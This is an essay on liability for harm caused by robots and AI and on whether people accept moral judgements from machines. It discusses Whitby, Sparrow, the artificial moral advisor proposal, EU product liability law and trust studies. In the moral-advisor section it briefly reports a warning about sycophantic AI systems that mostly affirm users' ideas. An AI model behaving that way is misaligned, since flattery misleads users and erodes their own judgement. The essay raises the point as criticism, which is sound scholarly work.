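The group knew that robots might learn, and said that designers sometimes have to think ahead for that reason. But they had no real reply to Matthias. They wrote that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame", which is false when nobody is at fault. The register is a better answer because a keeper accepts responsibility in advance, whether or not they predict the accident. This can settle who pays even when nobody is to blame.

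Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, doubted that naming one responsible person would be realistic. She imagined a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink without ever spilling anything or scalding anyone. It works so well that some patients start wetting the bed. Staff fit catheters, and some patients become incontinent and stay in hospital longer because they now need specialist accommodation. Other patients fall on the way to the toilet. The robot has no defect, and looking up its keeper would not show who should have foreseen these effects. Boddington wanted makers and users to study such effects together in the place where the robot would work.

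Whitby's 2015 chapter gives similar advice, based on aviation, where automation made flying safer and more efficient. He recommended that medicine involve its professionals fully in changes to procedures at every stage, stressing that aviation hadn't made its gains by building the technology and simply requiring professionals to use it. He also thought medicine could learn from how aviation negotiated responsibility for errors. Under this approach, the doctors in the leukaemia case would have helped decide, before the hospital started using the program, who would check its rules and what doctors should do when they disagreed with it.

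This comes close to the practical alternative that Ennals had found missing from the *Handbook*. But it may be harder to achieve in hospitals than in aviation. A plane crash is public and usually kills the pilot as well, so everybody involved wants to know the cause, whereas the harm from a wrong prescription can look like the natural course of the disease.

### The law at the end of 2026

In the European Union, the law on compensation now relies less on finding someone at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It covers AI and other software, as LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) explains. The patient with leukaemia would still have to show that the program was defective and caused the harm. But courts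 may presume either point when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide by the law firm Reed Smith. The guide adds that manufacturers have a defence if they can prove that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This could leave some victims of a learning machine uncompensated, although countries may drop the defence, and Finland excludes it. Under the European Union's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), national law still governs claims based on contract or on somebody's fault, so the patient could still sue a careless doctor or hospital. Three countries had finished adopting the directive by August, while Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Austria had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. The European Commission proposed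 a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right thought the existing AI Act was enough.

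## Whether people will accept moral judgements from machines

A program that overlooks an enlarged spleen makes a medical error, but a benefits program can have every fact right and still treat somebody unjustly, because its rules also settle moral questions, such as whether to stop a payment before or after asking the claimant to explain. *Computing Machinery and Morality* (Whitby, 2007) started from programs that make moral judgements. AI already supported decisions in financial services, engineering and management, and developers had since tried to extend it to patient care, entitlement to social benefits and even ethical advice for medical professionals.

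Questions about whether a program like this understands right and wrong, or whether a machine could be moral at all, quickly become complicated. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Introduction*, describe an argument by Drew McDermott, who takes the typical ethical dilemma to be one where somebody knows what is right but is tempted by self-interest to do otherwise. McDermott traces such dilemmas to the peculiar architecture of the human brain, and so thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could build a machine complex enough to act morally or immorally. Critics reply that a dilemma is normally a case where someone doesn't know which action is right. By this point the argument is about the meaning of "dilemma", which makes no difference to a claimant waiting for a decision.

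Whitby proposed a clearer question instead: under what circumstances, if any, would people accept a moral judgement made by some sort of machine? He borrowed the method, and most of the title, from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" because defining its terms by common usage seemed to lead to a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. A poll would be quite useful for Whitby's question because it concerns what people would accept, whereas popular opinion can't show whether a machine thinks.

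Whitby argued that people would sometimes accept moral judgements from machines, and that this raises urgent practical problems. The argument doesn't require the machine to have any moral understanding. If a doctor withdraws treatment because a program recommends it, the people who wrote the program have influenced whether the patient lives.

Whitby qualified the argument in two notes. In one, he warned readers never to confuse the fact that computers make these decisions with the claim that this is desirable. He thought the practice had serious problems, so the paper does not support automating a government benefits office.

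In the other note, Whitby concedes that real people rarely make free and rational decisions about which moral judgements to accept, because authority, social expectations and religion limit their choices. He sets this aside to keep the argument clear, but that leaves it unclear what counts as acceptance. A clerk may follow the program because a manager counts how often each clerk overrides it, and the claimant whose money stops hasn't accepted anything. If the clerk's obedience counts as acceptance, existing systems already prove Whitby right, but they provide very little evidence about whether machines can persuade anyone. Otherwise, he needs other evidence that people will accept moral judgements from machines.

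### The logical myth

One reason to accept a machine's judgement is that computers seem to have no prejudices. Whitby attributed this impression to the "logical myth", roughly the belief that a computer works by pure logic and must therefore be neutral. He wrote that in practice computers embody and express their designers' prejudices, which can be a serious problem.

Suppose a benefits office's program stops a single parent's payment if the parent has shared an address with another adult for more than 28 days. Unlike a prejudiced clerk, who might be harsher towards claimants with foreign names, the program ignores names and treats every shared address alike. But somebody decided that the other adult is probably a partner with an income. That is a reasonable guess for some households, but not for a mother who has moved in with her sister because she can't afford the rent.

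The program always reasons correctly from the rule, but the rule is prejudiced, so the program's conclusions are too. Its prejudice also reaches more people than the clerk's, because it applies the same assumption to all single parents in the country and not just to the people in one queue. And if the mother believes that a computer can't be prejudiced, she may not bother to appeal.

Others have attacked the same belief more recently. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) take as axioms the slogans that algorithms can replace people and that algorithms cannot be biased, and find that together these quickly lead to absurdity. This might happen because a program that perfectly replaced a prejudiced clerk would have to be prejudiced too. They also find that people use the word "bias" in more than one sense. Western Sydney University's *Can a machine be racist*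 discusses "technochauvinism", Meredith Broussard's term for the assumption that computers are better than humans.

Whitby attributes a machine's prejudice to its designers, which fits a program whose rules they wrote. A model trained on twenty years of benefit decisions could learn the prejudices of the clerks who made them, even if its designers neither shared those prejudices nor noticed them in the data.

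### Can anyone build a moral advisor, and should they?

By 2011 Whitby was describing machine moral advice as already under way. *On Computable Morality* opens by asking whether humanity is ready or willing to accept machines as moral advisors. It then asks whether this research should be controlled, or banned on ethical grounds, and what kind of controls would be appropriate.

Whitby began the chapter by separating the question "Can it be done and, if so, how?" from "Should it be done?" People who confuse the two tend to think that showing a machine can give sound moral advice settles whether to use one, or that disliking the idea shows it can't work. Whitby also noted that the questions overlap, because some technical methods may be more acceptable than others. His remark about the predictability of rule-based systems was an example.

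Predictability matters to someone who has to check moral advice. An official can read the rule about shared addresses, see that it will catch the mother living with her sister, and change it before it harms her. With a trained model, the official may have to test thousands of invented claimants to find the same pattern. But a predictable system can still be unjust, as the rule about shared addresses is to the mother.

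Whitby was arguing against the approach taken by the editors of *Machine Ethics*, the collection in which his chapter appeared. Anderson and Anderson define their field as developing ethics for machines, as opposed to ethics for the people who use them. Susan Leigh Anderson thinks the ultimate goal is a machine that reasons about ethics for itself, but she recommends starting with a program that only advises people. Her main reason is that nobody has to decide whether an advisor has moral standing, whereas an autonomous machine would need to know whether to count itself when calculating what to do.

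Anderson also thinks machines may apply a moral theory better than the average person, because people become inconsistent when their emotions carry them away. She is right about consistency, but the benefits program is completely consistent too, and anyone who infers fairness from consistency has fallen for the logical myth. To her credit, she adds that machines should not act autonomously where people disagree about what is right, and that a machine should be able to justify its behaviour in language people can understand.

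Anderson treats advice as the cautious first step. If people readily accept a machine's advice, as Whitby predicts, this step is less cautious than it looks, because the difference between advising and deciding may be only a formality. Controls that apply only to autonomous machines would then miss much of the problem.

A ban on research into "moral machines" would also miss the benefits program, because its developers would probably describe it as administrative software even though it makes moral judgements. Regulating use would be more practical, for example by requiring the office to publish the rule and to give someone the power and time to reverse the result.

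### An advisor with your own values

The best-known argument for such machines is much more optimistic. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from ordinary ways in which people fall short of their own standards. You want to recycle a cup, but you often choose the wrong bin because you don't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of each bin go. You want to buy free-range eggs, but you don't have time to investigate the farms, so you go by the picture on the box.

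Their advisor would work as follows:

1. The user gives it moral criteria, such as concern for animals or fair pay. If the user has no clear principles, the software asks what he or she thinks right in various situations and works out rules from the answers.
2. It gathers the relevant facts, which might include how a restaurant's suppliers treat their animals.
3. It compares the options with the user's criteria and recommends the best match, perhaps with a ranking of the others.

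Giubilini and Savulescu compare the artificial advisor with the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows all the non-moral facts, can hold them all in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. According to Firth's theory, a moral statement is one to which this observer would react in a certain way, for instance with approval. The artificial advisor would also be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but not absolute, because its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". They think this respects, and even increases, the user's autonomy.

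In the simplest examples the machine hardly makes a moral judgement, because the user decides that animals matter and the software just finds a suitable restaurant. An app from the Humane Eating Project already did this. The machine has a larger role when the user's values conflict, for example when the only vegetarian restaurant nearby underpays its staff. Someone then has to decide how to weigh cruelty to animals against unfairness to waiters, and a user who has never thought about it will probably get the designer's weighting. The designer also chooses which criteria the software offers.

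An advisor that follows the user's values may also fail to challenge them when they are wrong, as a good friend sometimes would. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, warns of sycophantic systems that mostly affirm the user's ideas, and observes that critical judgement needs resistance to develop. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the risk that people will lose their moral skills by relying on such machines, and argue that an advisor should inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them how. Developers who try to supply correct values instead run the opposite risk, since according to *AI Moral Enhancement*, existing proposals assume moral knowledge that we don't have.

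The benefits office doesn't fit the proposal, because the office chooses the criteria and the program applies them to someone else, who may reject all of them.

### Adam's father

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thinks the whole project misunderstands ethics. The main example in *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) is Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued all his life for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and can't decide. He installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its recommendation, and sleeps well.

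Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a good garage decide what is wrong with his car. Neither is being shallow, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they did the sensible thing. Adam can't do this with his moral dilemma, because any remorse will be about his own decision, however good the app's record. Sparrow concludes that moral dilemmas belong to particular people in a way that sums and engine faults do not.

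He accepts that Adam may ask for advice, but he thinks the weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it and on whether that person's life shows an understanding of what is at stake. A machine has no such life and can't take responsibility for what it says. At most it can help as a book does, by explaining a concept or offering a new way to see the choice.

Adam seems foolish, but he would seem just as foolish if he had sent the details to a panel of human ethicists and obeyed their reply without thinking. That part of the objection concerns how he used the advice, and would not apply to someone who argued with the app for a week. Sparrow's further claim about moral authority is more plausible at a bedside than in a benefits office, where we generally want officials to apply fair rules rather than draw on their life histories.

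Sparrow cites *On Computable Morality*, along with work by Savulescu and his co-authors, for the view that an app could in principle provide moral expertise. That puts Whitby and Sparrow on opposite sides of the "can" question. Yet Sparrow's story of Adam fits Whitby's prediction very well. Adam accepts the machine's judgement immediately, and Sparrow objects that he shouldn't have. If machines lack moral authority and people will obey them anyway, the practical problems are more urgent.

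Whitby needs to answer Giubilini and Savulescu in particular. They can agree that people will accept machine judgements but deny that this is mainly a problem, since the advice would bring people closer to their own values. Whitby has to reply that designers keep considerable control over the advice even when users choose the criteria, and that many systems don't let the person affected choose anything. Both points seem right to the extent that real products resemble the benefits program more than the restaurant guide.

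### What people say about machine advice and what it does to them

Whitby made a prediction about people, so psychologists can test it once they settle what "accept" means. A person can say they trust an advisor, rate a piece of advice highly, or act on it, and may do one of these without doing the others.

The evidence on stated trust seems to count against Whitby. Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with a total of 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. For the first study, they recruited 1,100 people in the United Kingdom and kept 1,008 after attention checks. Each participant read two dilemmas. In one, killing somebody was the means of saving others, as when people hiding from soldiers must smother a crying baby. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients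 into a room with one soldier.

For each dilemma, participants first judged what the person facing it should do. They then read an advisor's recommendation, with a short reason, and rated the advisor from 1 to 7. Each participant saw either only human experts or only AI advisors. Both kinds of advisor gave the same verdicts and reasons, so any difference in the ratings should come from what participants thought of the source.

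Participants trusted the AI advisors less than human ones and were less willing to rely on them about other issues. They would also blame a person more for following an AI's advice than a human's. Even those who agreed with an AI this time expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human.

However, trust depended more on whether people agreed with the advice than on whether the advisor was human. Myers and Everett report an F statistic for each factor, which is larger when the factor accounts for more of the variation in the ratings relative to chance. For agreement, it was 321 in the dilemmas like the crying baby and 208 in those like the gas, compared with 13 and 53 for whether the advisor was human. People may distrust a machine much less when its advice matches what they already think.

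The content of the advice also mattered. In the first study, participants trusted advisors less in dilemmas like the crying baby if the advisors favoured killing one person for the greater good. In dilemmas like the gas, this difference appeared only when the researchers allowed for whether participants agreed with the advice. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* (2025) adds that people had less trust in advisors who put a greater number of strangers before people closer to home. Participants expected AI to give this kind of utilitarian advice, and they may be right, since Richter cites research in which more recent ChatGPT models gave rather utilitarian answers.

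None of this refutes Whitby, who asked whether people would accept a machine's judgement under any circumstances. People can trust a machine less than a person and still trust it quite often. Circumstances do seem to matter. Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* describes experiments by Bigman and Gray in which people disliked machines making moral decisions, even when a human had made the same ones. Giving the machine an emotional voice didn't help. But people slightly preferred an expert machine's decision to an average doctor's, and some were willing to let a machine advise the person deciding.

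Ratings of quality are more favourable to machines. Richter cites Dillion and colleagues (2025), who compared a language model's advice with an ethicist's, as evidence that people perceive chatbots as more trustworthy than human experts in ethics. This is compatible with Myers and Everett's findings because the two studies measured different things. Myers and Everett gave both kinds of advisor the same few sentences. When a model and an ethicist each write their own advice, the model's can be rated higher because people find it more thoughtful or better explained, so a person could dislike the idea of a machine advisor and still prefer its answer.

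Neither result shows whether advice changes anyone's mind. An experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2023), which Myers and Everett describe, comes closer. Participants read advice written by ChatGPT before judging whether it is acceptable to push one man off a footbridge to save five others. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from a human advisor. People found the sacrifice more or less acceptable depending on what the advice recommended, and the effect was the same whether they thought the advisor was a human or a machine. If that holds more widely, surveys of trust will underestimate how far people accept what machines tell them.

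Even so, nobody in that experiment had to push anyone. Reliance in Whitby's sense would mean that the machine changed what someone did when facing a real decision. Richter writes that users often turn to chatbots for moral orientation, mostly quietly, although nobody designed them for that purpose. This is better evidence than a survey about imaginary advisors, because the users chose to ask. But it doesn't establish reliance, since someone can ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague, find the answer convincing, and then do nothing.

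Institutions can act on a machine's moral judgements whether or not people accept them. The mother who moved in with her sister never asked the program for advice, but her payment stops if the office acts on the program's judgement, whatever she thinks of AI. The office can do that even if none of its clerks trust the machine.
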